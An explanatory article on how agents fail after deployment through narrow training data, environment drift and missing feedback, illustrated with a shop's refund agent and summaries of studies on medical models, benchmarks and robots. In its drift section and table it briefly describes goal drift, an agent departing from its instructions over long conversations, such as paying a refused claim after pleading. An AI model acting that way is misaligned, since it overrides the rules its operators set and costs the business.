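# Narrow training data, drift and missing feedback in agents that learn in changing environments

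## The three failure sources and the agents they affect

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and takes actions that help determine what it observes next. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars, software that matches taxi drivers with passengers, and assistants that run on large language models and can send emails or move money. Developers train an agent on a limited set of real or simulated situations, then deploy it in an environment that those situations only partly represent. It may perform worse than their tests suggested, or perform well at first and get worse over the following months. Three conditions contribute to this: the training data covers too few situations, the world changes after training, and errors go unreported, so neither the agent nor its developers learn of them.

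### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop trains a language model to handle refunds, using two years of conversations between its customers and its human support staff. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent can look up the order, ask for a photograph, refund the money, refuse, or hand the case to a person. This is an ordinary job for an agent, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* includes resolving a customer service issue among its example workflows.

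A language model can write "your refund is on its way" without paying anybody, so the agent's action needs a careful definition. The customer-service part of *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a benchmark for chat assistants, treats the executed tool call (a command the model sends to another program) as the decision and gives no credit for an approval in words alone. *τ-bench* (2024), an older test that includes a retail agent, also computes its score from the state of the database at the end of the conversation and the messages the agent sent. A message is still an action, since the customer will answer it.

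An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write it as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of action aₜ at step t given the history hₜ of everything the agent has observed, done and received as reward so far. The agent relies on this history because it cannot see the true state of the world, such as whether the kettle broke in the van or on the customer's kitchen floor. For an agent built on a language model, the policy amounts to the model's trained parameters.

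Companies also call their written rules a "policy", and the prompt in the *τ²-Bench* benchmark (2025) instructs a customer-service agent to follow one. Below, *refund rules* means that document and *policy* means only the trained decision rule. The two can differ, for example when the refund rules allow returns for 30 days but the policy, trained on the decisions of lenient staff, grants a refund on day 40.

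The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of situations in the data used to train the policy. Here it covers two years of clothes, kettles and phone chargers, in proportion to how often people complained about each. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that agents that learn from a numerical reward should keep learning in use, defines *deployment* as integrating a trained policy into its intended operating environment, where it makes real decisions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation", which includes a trial on one customer in twenty.

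The *horizon* is the number of steps an agent takes in one run. For the refund agent, a run is one case and a step is one message or one tool call. *PersonaChatBench* caps its conversations at 24 agent messages. A driving system that makes ten decisions a second takes 24 steps in under three seconds. Earlier runs also affect later ones. A customer whom the agent refuses in March may word the next claim differently in April, and may tell friends how to word theirs.

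### Where the errors come from

Narrow training data can harm an agent's performance from the day it is deployed. If the shop's records hold thousands of complaints about clothes and almost none about presents, they offer little guidance on a case where the recipient didn't pay for the parcel and the buyer never saw it. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022), a survey of methods for detecting failing models, gives this as one cause of failure. The training examples do not capture the complexity of the problem, and the model behaves unexpectedly on the kinds of input they leave out. Adding more records of the same kind does not help. *Data diversity* is how much of the range of relevant situations the data covers, so a million clothing returns may have less of it than ten thousand mixed ones.

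The environment can also change after training. The shop may start selling goods from outside merchants, management may cut the return period from 30 days to 14, or fraudsters may learn to generate photographs of cracks. Behdin and colleagues count four sources of such change, including the agent's own conduct. For example, a shop that pays refunds without asking questions will soon attract different customers. Often the agent's observations don't include the cause of the change, which Bayram and colleagues call hidden context. Their example is a system that predicts the Earth's temperature from place and time alone, and becomes steadily less accurate because its inputs contain no information about climate change. The refund agent has the same problem when a courier starts packing kettles badly and the order record has no field for packing.

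Some errors also go unreported. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may complain or just shop elsewhere, and one whom it wrongly pays is unlikely to complain. A *feedback signal* is information about how well an action turned out that reaches the agent or its developers. When nobody complains, the log may contain only a closed conversation, with no such signal. Rao and colleagues list the lack of "ground truth" (records of the right answer to check against) as a barrier to monitoring, separate from the difficulty of detecting drift. Citing earlier work, they explain that after deployment, correct labels often come late, cost a lot or never arrive. One participant in their workshops expected only unhappy people to answer pop-up surveys, if anyone did. In that case, the shop would hear about some wrong refusals and almost no wrong payments.

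Missing feedback need not cause an agent's first wrong choice, but it lets the agent keep making that choice. Narrow data and a changed world are distinguished mostly by when the decision became wrong. If the agent would have decided the same case wrongly at launch, the fault lies in the data. If the decision was right then and is wrong now, the world has changed. The first fault calls for wider data and the second for newer data, but a developer who discovers the failure later and has kept no dated cases cannot easily tell which one occurred. This test does not settle every case. Behdin and colleagues class situations that lay outside a finite training phase as a source of change, though one could equally call them gaps in the data.

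### Predictors, frozen agents and learning agents

If the shop had used its model only to estimate each claim's chance of fraud, and had filed the estimates for a yearly report, the model would have been a frozen predictor. A frozen predictor's training can be too narrow, conditions can change after training, and its errors can go unnoticed for years. But one error doesn't lead to another, because the estimates don't affect later claims.

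Few useful predictors remain this harmless. Once clerks begin to refuse claims with high scores, customers respond, and earlier estimates change later claims. Researchers call this performative prediction, which Behdin and colleagues mention as closely related to the change that agents bring on themselves. So whether a model "only predicts" depends on what people do with its output. OpenAI's guide instead sets apart applications in which the language model does not control the workflow. That is a sensible distinction for builders, but the spread of errors depends on whether outputs alter later inputs.

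When the shop first launches the refund agent, it is a frozen agent, which acts but does not change its policy after training. Behdin and colleagues call this arrangement train-then-fix and point out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, worked this way. For some problems, a frozen agent will always be enough. Their example is a checkers engine that has provably solved the game and could not win more often by learning.

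A frozen agent at a refund desk has all the predictor's exposures and two more. The first is *compounding error*, which means that one mistake within a run can lead to situations where more are likely. For example, the agent looks up the wrong order, asks for a photograph of the wrong item, and then rejects the photograph because it does not match. The second is that, across runs, the agent's decisions affect who writes in and what they claim. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, makes a similar distinction between the errors agents inherit from the underlying model and the compounding failures they add by acting over several steps. It also gives financial transfers as an example of an irreversible outcome, and a paid refund is close to one.

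A learning agent keeps changing its policy while it works. Behdin and colleagues formalize this with a learning rule that maps the agent's history to one of the policies it could represent. A continual learner never settles on one policy, as a frozen agent has, so with good feedback it can adapt when its environment changes. Learning also adds a source of error, because the agent's new training data comes from its own decisions and a wrong decision can become part of what it learns.

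Missing feedback is also a bigger problem for an agent that keeps learning than for a frozen one, because a frozen agent without a signal keeps its existing policy and faults, while a learner that updates on a misleading signal can acquire new faults. Behdin and colleagues, who want far more continual learning than the industry practises, concede that an agent with no reward has nothing to learn from and that a failing sensor can corrupt the signal. They limit their case to deployments with a trustworthy signal.

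An agent that is periodically retrained falls between frozen and learning. If engineers retrain the refund agent every quarter on recent conversations, it is frozen for three months at a time, but over a year it learns from cases that its own earlier versions handled. Behdin and colleagues count retraining as full continual learning when the agent triggers it itself. The damage that can follow seems to depend less on who starts the retraining than on where the data comes from. An agent that keeps notes on past cases is also hard to classify. Its parameters never change, but a wrong note about a courier can affect later decisions much as a bad update would.

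### What "drift" can mean

The word *drift* has at least three meanings in this literature. Bayram and colleagues wrote their survey partly because authors had been using different terms for the same change and the same term for different changes.

Drift is most often a change in the world. Let X be what a model receives (the customer's message and the order record) and y the right answer. The joint distribution P(X, y), which describes how often each pairing occurs, is the product of P(X), the frequency of the inputs, and P(y | X), the probability that an answer is right for a given input. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X, y), but acknowledges a rival scheme in which concept drift is only one kind of "dataset shift", alongside *covariate shift*, a change in P(X) alone. The narrower usage is more helpful for repairing an agent, because after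 a covariate shift the old records are still correct but in the wrong proportions, whereas after concept drift in the narrow sense some of them contain wrong answers.

Whether the input or the right answer has changed can depend on what the model receives. In the example of the shorter return period, if the agent's input includes the text of the refund rules, then the input has changed, but the right answer to each combination of claim and rules has not. If the agent learned the 30-day limit only from old decisions, the same message now has a different right answer.

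Authors also disagree about seasons. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) limits concept drift to unforeseeable change, so it treats hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the concept, whereas Behdin and colleagues include seasonal variation among the changes that agents face. Whether a season amounts to drift for an agent depends on whether its training data contained that season. For example, the return of Christmas presents in January is a large drift for an agent trained on data from March to October, but not for one trained on two full years.

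People also use "drift" to mean a fall in a model's performance. Bayram and colleagues call this model degradation and distinguish it from changes in the data. The distinction is useful because the inputs can shift without affecting accuracy, in which case a detector that monitors only the inputs raises a false alarm. A learning agent can also get worse through bad updates even when its environment hasn't changed.

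Work on language model agents uses "drift" in a newer sense. The *Technical Report* (2025) on evaluating goal drift uses the term "goal drift" for an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) examines the same tendency over long contexts. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes "context drift" over the turns of a conversation. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses simulations to extend the idea to teams of agents whose coordination decays. None of these kinds of drift requires a change in the model's parameters. The policy π(a | h) is the same function at message 30 as at message 2, but h is much longer. If few training conversations ran that long, some goal drift may be a result of narrow training data, though this is a conjecture.

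From here on, the terms have the meanings below. Covariate shift and concept drift are both kinds of environment drift.

| Term | What changes | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Environment drift | After training, the situations the agent meets, what its actions cause, or what counts as success | The payment tool starts holding every refund for a manager's approval |
| Covariate shift | The frequency of inputs; the right answer to each stays the same | Complaints about phones go from rare to common |
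| Concept drift | The right answer to the same input | A cracked screen used to earn a refund and now earns a repair |
| Model drift | The deployed model's performance, which falls over time for whatever cause | The share of correct decisions drops between spring and autumn |
| Goal drift | The agent's adherence to its instructions during a long run | After thirty messages of pleading, the agent pays a claim it would have refused at the second |

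### Feedback loops, wanted and unwanted

"Feedback loop" is easier to misread than "drift" because people use it for both a solution and a problem. Behdin and colleagues urge practitioners to build feedback loops so that information about results flows back into the policy. Rao and colleagues also use the phrase with approval, for comparing tests before deployment with what happens afterwards. The European Union's AI Act uses it for a hazard. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires that high-risk systems which continue to learn in use "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs.

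*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the mechanism more generally, as a model's outputs influencing the data distribution and therefore its own inputs. This can happen without learning. If the refund agent pays for cracked kettles without asking for a photograph, word spreads and the share of false claims rises, even though the agent's parameters stay the same. Learning makes the loop tighter, for instance if the shop gives the agent its own approvals as examples of correct decisions. A loop is not necessarily harmful. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) concludes that loops in automated decision systems can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias.

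A feedback signal is information about whether the agent's action was right, such as what warehouse staff record after inspecting the returned kettle. In a harmful feedback loop, the agent's outputs change its later inputs or training data in a way that makes its errors more frequent or harder to notice. The shop can easily have the harmful loop without the signal if approvals accumulate in the records and no one opens the parcels. The planned cycle of collecting failures in use, retraining, testing and redeploying is called the *flywheel* rather than a feedback loop.

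An agent can also receive feedback that is wrong. The shop gets plenty of customer satisfaction ratings quickly, but they are likely to go up with every refund, whether or not it was deserved. A refund agent that learned from these ratings would have no feedback identifying undeserved refunds, its most expensive errors.

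## How environments change after deployment

Covariate shift and concept drift are changes in different factors of the joint distribution of inputs x and right answers y:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Let P₀ be the distribution during training and Pₜ the distribution at a later time t. Covariate shift means that Pₜ(x) ≠ P₀(x) while Pₜ(y | x) = P₀(y | x). Concept drift, in the narrow sense, means that Pₜ(y | x) ≠ P₀(y | x), whether or not P(x) has changed.

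### Both kinds of drift at the refund desk

An agent's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on each kind of input, weighted by P(x). Suppose 90% of the shop's claims concern clothes and 10% concern phones, and the refund agent gets 2% of the clothing claims and 20% of the phone claims wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. If phones become half of all claims, the rate rises to 11%, even though the agent is as accurate on each kind of claim as before. A shift towards clothes would have lowered the rate. Covariate shift is therefore harmful only when it moves cases towards inputs that the agent handles badly.

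Now suppose that cracked phone screens make up 5% of all claims and the agent correctly refunds 90% of them. The shop then starts repairing cracked screens instead. If nobody tells the agent, it will keep issuing those refunds, which are now wrong and make up 4.5% of all its decisions. Customers still send the same messages in the same proportions, so a developer who watched only the incoming claims would see no difference. Somebody has to check the answers to detect a change in P(y | x).

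### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The repair rule is a sudden change that makes the old answers wrong from a particular date. Fraud with generated photographs is more likely to spread gradually as customers learn the trick, so no week looks very different from the last. The wave of unwanted presents recurs every January. Behdin and colleagues similarly distinguish periodic changes, such as daily and seasonal cycles, from unpredictable ones.

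The pattern of change affects how useful old data is. After a sudden change in the rules, the shop should stop training on earlier decisions about cracked screens. If it also deletes last winter's records, its agent will have to learn about the January presents again every year. Gradual change makes the choice harder, because last year's photographs of cracked kettles are still somewhat useful but not fully reliable.

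### Four sources of change

Behdin and colleagues classify changes by their cause. One cause is the agent's own actions. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting the same kind of content changes what its users like. At Lyft, a ride-hailing company, assigning a driver to a passenger moves the driver across the city and changes which matches are possible next.

The environment's dynamics also change for reasons outside the agent's control, including market movements, new regulations and hardware wear. Even in a seemingly fixed environment, an industrial robot arm that repeats one task for years loses accuracy as its joints degrade.

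Goals can change while everything else stays the same. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward, the reward function expresses the goal, and its designers may revise it when priorities or safety rules change. If the shop's managers decide that losing a loyal customer is worse than paying a doubtful claim, the right answer to many familiar messages changes immediately. If an agent has several objectives, both the list of objectives and their relative weights can change.

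The remaining source is situations that never came up in training, which Behdin and colleagues call emergent novelty. For these situations, P₀(x) was zero or close to it, so training provided little or no evidence about P(y | x). The worst cases are "black swan" events, which are rare and very harmful, and an agent may treat them as impossible. For the refund agent, one might be a safety recall in which thousands of customers report the same dangerous kettle.

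Most deployments face several of these sources of change at once. Behdin and colleagues judge that the agent's own actions dominate at Lyft, novelty dominates for Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, and changed dynamics dominate when a robot moves from simulation to the real world. These are the researchers' own ratings, not measurements of how much each source contributed. The source still matters in practice because it determines who could have warned the developers. A shop's managers know when they will change the refund rules, but nobody there knows when a new fraud will start.

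### The Rusting Pendulum

To show what changing dynamics do to a frozen policy, Behdin and colleagues built a simulation called the Rusting Pendulum. A rigid rod hangs from a hinge, and the agent applies a torque (a turning force) to swing it upright and keep it there. At each step it observes the rod's two position coordinates and its angular velocity. The reward is −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001A²), where θ is the angle from upright, ω the angular velocity and A the torque, so it is closest to zero when the rod stands still and upright with little effort. The velocity changes as follows:

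ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + (3g/(2l) · yₜ + 3/(ml²) · Aₜ − bₜωₜ)Δt

Here yₜ is one of the rod's coordinates, g is gravity, l and m are the rod's length and mass, and Δt is the duration of a step. The term bₜωₜ represents rust, which slows the rod. The coefficient bₜ grows roughly with the square of time, plus some random noise. The agent doesn't observe bₜ, so the same position and speed may require a larger torque late in the run than at the start, which is concept drift in the narrow sense.

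One agent learned throughout a single episode of 250,000 steps with no resets. It used Sarsa(λ), a standard method that, after every step, updates estimates of how good each action is. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy without further learning. They ran the same comparison on an ordinary pendulum and repeated the experiment 30 times.

On the ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. On the rusting pendulum, the copies got worse as the joint stiffened because they had not learned to apply the larger torques it required, while the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. The researchers plot the results as curves without giving average returns, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. They acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. The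 set-up also favours the learning agent because it receives an exact reward at every step, and the researchers did not compare it with a frozen policy trained on many levels of friction.

### Measured decline in deployed models

Designers can choose how fast a simulated pendulum rusts, but to measure how quickly real models decline, researchers need dated records and a model that nobody has updated. *Drift Happens* (2026) points out that the usual test, on examples held back from the training data, cannot measure this decline if those examples come from the same period. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that a dataset collected at one moment cannot reveal drift, however researchers divide it.

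*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four medical AI systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment, while nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds. The study measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance. It also measured calibration, or whether the predicted risks match what happens. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

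| System | AUROC: validation | AUROC: months 0–5 | AUROC: month 6 onward | Slope: validation | Slope: months 0–5 | Slope: month 6 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

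All four declined gradually. In systems A and B, calibration deteriorated within months while the ranking of patients barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. A badly calibrated model can rank patients correctly but put too many or too few of them above the alert threshold.

Kopanitsa found that the decline in calibration was more strongly associated with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, than with changes in patient demographics. The model's environment therefore includes the hospital's record-keeping. The finding is an association across four systems, and staff reactions could explain part of it. If nurses act on a warning and prevent a patient from deteriorating, the predicted risk will look too high.

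A much larger study found a less steady decline. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a tool that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The records cover more than five million veterans a year. Performance did not decline significantly on any measure between the 2016 and 2018 risk scores, but between the 2016 and 2020 scores the positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who did have the outcome) fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Most of the shifts in the algorithm's inputs came with the COVID-19 pandemic.

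That fall can be explained by the outcome becoming less common, so it does not show that the algorithm became worse at picking out patients at risk. The algorithm always flags the top 10% of scores, and in both years it caught about 48% of the veterans who had the outcome. Over the period, the share of all veterans who had the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Catching 48% of this smaller group with the same number of flags gives a positive predictive value of about 14.4%, almost exactly what Kolla and colleagues observed. Overall accuracy also stayed the same. The health service still had an estimated 18,288 extra false alarms, but a better ranking algorithm might not have avoided many of them.

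The choice of measure can also hide a decline. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* applied a model trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but the average daily error in the number of beds it predicted rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Part of that increase arose because the 0.04 was measured on the model's training data. But a version retrained every six months reached an AUROC of 0.893 over the same years, so the original model had fallen behind even though its own AUROC rose.

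The pace of change varies widely between tasks. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) reports that a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator met its targets for up to five months and then fell below them. Its precision dropped sharply, and the researchers' checks on the inputs did not explain the drop. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a frozen fraud model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. Retrained versions did better but also declined after each retraining.

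At the other extreme, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models from Hong Kong hospitals on patients admitted in 2018. A model trained only on admissions from 2008 reached an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on 2017 and 0.881 for the best, trained on 2013. The 2008 model scored less than 0.03 below both, perhaps because the signs that a patient is close to death change more slowly than mobile tariffs or fraud.

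These differences are a reason for caution about any general rate of decline. An often-cited 2022 study by Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for medical laboratories, cites that figure and warns against reading it as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. Most of the measurements are also of predictors rather than agents, because it is easier to check later whether a patient died than whether a whole sequence of actions was right.

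### Hidden rule changes in AdaExploreBench

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents built on language models in an artificial environment where the right answers are always known. In each of 256 episodes, an agent does a job in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. As a production planner, for example, it decides whether to leave a work order in sequence, move it within its line, authorise overtime or send it elsewhere. Each case has eight numerical fields, and a hidden rule based on three of them determines the reward for each of the four actions. The rule may add up the fields, require all of several conditions, require at least one of them, or check the fields in order of priority. The agent knows these four types of rule but not which one applies.

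An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 cases, called probes, and see the payoff every action would have produced. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without announcement. A new field replaces one of the relevant fields, and a second field reverses its effect, so that high values that used to favour strong action now favour weak action. The agent keeps its probe results and a record of its payoffs, but can no longer see completed cases. It can discover the change only from a falling score or by probing again.

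The main measure, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for a choice that is nearly the best. Each choice is scored by where its payoff lies between the worst available (0) and the best (1). If p is the agent's average score and b is the average expected from random choice, calibrated accuracy is (p − b)/(1 − b), so random choice scores 0% and perfect choice 100%. A separate score, change recognition, compares the agent's descriptions of the rule before and after the change with the actual change. The last column below gives the improvement in calibrated accuracy when the rule stays the same throughout.

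| Model | Calibrated accuracy (%) | Change recognition (%) | Gain without a rule change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 25.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 10.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 13.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 6.3 | 0.6 |

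Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 6.2 points across the six models in their main results. The average is 5.3 points across all seven models they tested without a rule change. Both averages hide near-zero gains at both ends of the table. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B were choosing little better than at random before the rule changed. They had learned too little of the old rule for the change to hurt their performance much.

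OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gains little for a different reason. Wang and colleagues explain that its score with the change is already close to its score without one, and they credit its change recognition, the second best of the eight models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the change did hurt it. The six models that had learned something, including GPT-6 Sol, lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch after the change, and each was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level in the last two batches. GPT-6 Sol also used about 99 probes per episode when the rule changed and only 57 when it did not. It may have adapted by exploring more, which the score does not count, and explored too little in the stable environment to do its best there. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trails it by nine points when the rule changes but beats it by five when the rule stays fixed.

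In one episode, GPT-6 Sol acted as a production planner and missed a change despite having evidence of it. The rule at first called for stronger action when the production line's output was trending down, but after the change it called for stronger action when output was trending up. The agent ran two probes that differed only in this trend, and their payoffs showed the new direction. It then chose the strongest action for a case with a steeply falling trend, which had the lowest payoff of the four. Its final report correctly named the new field that had entered the rule but still gave the old direction for the trend. The same pattern held across all models. Agents identified 33.5% of the field replacements but only 10.8% of the reversals, and in 36.3% of episodes they described the rule identically before and after it changed.

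When Wang and colleagues forced agents to probe before every batch, average accuracy did not improve. Leaving completed cases in view raised it by 10.3 points across the seven models, about twice the gain from removing the rule change. A shortage of useful evidence therefore held these agents back more than drift did. But old evidence can also mislead, as Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the completed cases in view and almost stopped rechecking what it had learned before the change. Each episode in the benchmark has only one change, always of the same two-part kind, so the benchmark does not test how the agents would handle gradual or recurring drift.

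### Fixed environments in cybersecurity research

Many researchers train and test agents in environments that do not change, even where change is certain. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) to cybersecurity, where attackers adapt to every defence. They found that 23 papers (34.9%) failed to deal with changes in their task and another 13 (19.7%) dealt with them only in part. The other 30 handled change adequately or had a task without it. Papers most often failed to account for changes in how other actors behave, for example by assuming in a study of network defence that the attacker never changes strategy. Two reviewers judged each paper and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was unclear, so the count of papers that fell short is more likely to be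 too low than too high. The selection also favoured leading venues and frequently cited work.

McFadden and colleagues measured how much that assumption can hurt a defender's performance in a simulated network of 13 computers, where the best possible score is zero. A defender trained only against an attacker that heads straight for the critical server scored −19.0 against that attacker and −104.1 against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way. A defender trained against both did better against the second attacker, scoring −79.2, but worse against the first, scoring −40.2.

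## How narrow training data leaves an agent unprepared

In most of the refund agent's training records, the customer who writes is also the person who paid. Two decision rules therefore fit the records equally well: refund the person who writes, or refund the person who paid. Both rules give the same result for every ordinary clothing complaint, so training on another thousand of these would not favour either rule. The results differ when the recipient of a faulty present complains, and a few dozen examples of that kind could be enough for the agent to learn the right rule.

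### Why the usual test misses the gap

Claims about presents are as rare in the records that developers hold back for testing as in the training records. Suppose they make up 1% of claims, and the agent must either refund or refuse each claim. It decides 96% of ordinary claims correctly but only 52% of claims about presents, where a coin toss would get 50% right. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 96% + 0.01 × 52%, or about 95.6%.

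The shop could now pay for more ordinary examples, which might raise accuracy on ordinary claims to 97%, or for examples of presents, which might raise accuracy on those to 90%.

| Agent | Accuracy on the test (1% presents) | Accuracy in January (30% presents) |
|---|---|---|
| As first trained | 95.6% | 82.8% |
| With more ordinary examples | 96.6% | 83.5% |
| With examples of presents | 95.9% | 94.2% |

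More ordinary examples look like the better choice on the test, but they do almost nothing for the January customers. Measuring accuracy on presents separately would reveal the problem if the test included enough of them. A test of 500 claims would contain about five, and flipping a coin would get at least four of those five right almost one time in five.

### Game levels, rooms and objects

Researchers can separate the effects of diversity and quantity by giving every agent the same amount of practice and varying only the number of different situations it practises in. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) did this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, using 16 video games whose levels a program generates at random. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, and tested them on new levels. Agents trained on small sets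 did much better on the levels they had practised than on new ones, and in some games this gap closed only at about 10,000 levels. An earlier study of one of the games, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), found substantial overfitting below 4,000 levels and some even at 16,000.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, much as in the older Atari benchmark. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

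Robots show a similar pattern with far fewer training situations. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, studied robots that learn by copying human demonstrations. For each of two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, people recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different bottle or mouse in each. The researchers trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environment-object pairs, using between a small fraction and all of the demonstrations. They then scored the robots in eight new environments with new objects, because a policy's error on held-back demonstrations often failed to track how well the robot did the task.

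Extra demonstrations soon stopped helping. With 8 pairs, performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations, and with 32 pairs at about 1,600, which is 50 per pair in both cases. Extra pairs kept helping, roughly according to a power law:

1 − S = βX^α

Here S is the score out of 1, X is the number of pairs, and β and α are fitted constants, with α negative. Each doubling of X removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall, so further gains take more pairs as the score approaches 1. With 32 pairs, the score on the mouse task was 0.933. Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, but they did not test this. Still, 32 pairs were enough for success rates of 85% to 92.5% on four tasks, two of them new.

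### Variety that robots can do without

In the later paper *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined which differences between robot recordings are worth collecting. They drew three equally large sets for pretraining (a first, general round of training) from AgiBot World, a collection of over a million recordings from a single model of robot. The first set covered only a tenth of the scenarios, such as a kitchen counter or dining table. The second covered only the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the four test tasks. The third contained a tenth of the recordings of every task. After further training on identical examples of the test tasks, robots pretrained on these sets scored 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 out of 1, respectively.

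The broadest set gave the best results even though fewer of its recordings showed the skills the test required (59.2%, against 71.1% in the set chosen for relevance). With new objects and surroundings, it scored 0.13 higher than the set with few scenarios and 0.08 higher than the set with few tasks. Shi and colleagues conclude that variety of scenes matters more than variety of skills. However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of scene variety, since a tenth of the scenarios probably contains fewer skills as well.

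Differences in how fast people moved hurt performance. Two people may carry a slice of bread along the same path at different speeds, so the same camera view is paired with a short movement in one recording and a long one in the other. Shi and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the typical speed for each view and rescaled the recordings to that speed, while keeping the different paths. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as 2.5 times more pretraining data would have raised it.

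Shi and colleagues found that pretraining data did not need to include many kinds of robot. They compared a model pretrained on AgiBot World with one pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, which covers 22 kinds of robot, and adapted both to a robot arm that appeared only in Open X-Embodiment. The Open X-Embodiment model did slightly better with 125 examples per task, the two did equally well with 250, and the AgiBot World model did better with more. The two datasets also differ in quality and consistency, so the result does not show that a mixture of robots is useless in itself.

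### New environments for language model agents

For an agent built on a language model, the environment is the software it works in, such as a code repository or a website, and the tools it can use there. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and varied the number of environments, tasks and repeated attempts separately, each over a 32-fold range. When they varied environments or tasks, they kept the number of attempts and updates the same, so an agent with more environments practised less in each. They measured loss as −log p, where p is the success rate on a separate test, and fitted this curve to each quantity D:

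L = KD^(−α) + L∞

L∞ is the loss that remains however much D grows, and K is a constant. A larger α means increasing D helps more. Doubling D multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 2^(−α), which gives the last column below.

| What increases | α | Cut in reducible loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Separate worlds (repositories, apps, websites) | 0.44 | 26% |
| Variants of the tools and rules within a world | 0.28 | 18% |
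| Tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Repeated attempts at the same task in the same environment | 0.11 | 7% |
| New content or starting states in the same environment | 0.07 | 5% |

In one comparison on programming tasks, an agent trained in 64 variants of a single world solved 18.0% of problems in unfamiliar worlds. An agent trained with the same amount of compute in eight variants of each of eight worlds solved 26.1%. Adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments. He et al. claim that the ranking is general, but that the exact exponents vary between models and kinds of work.

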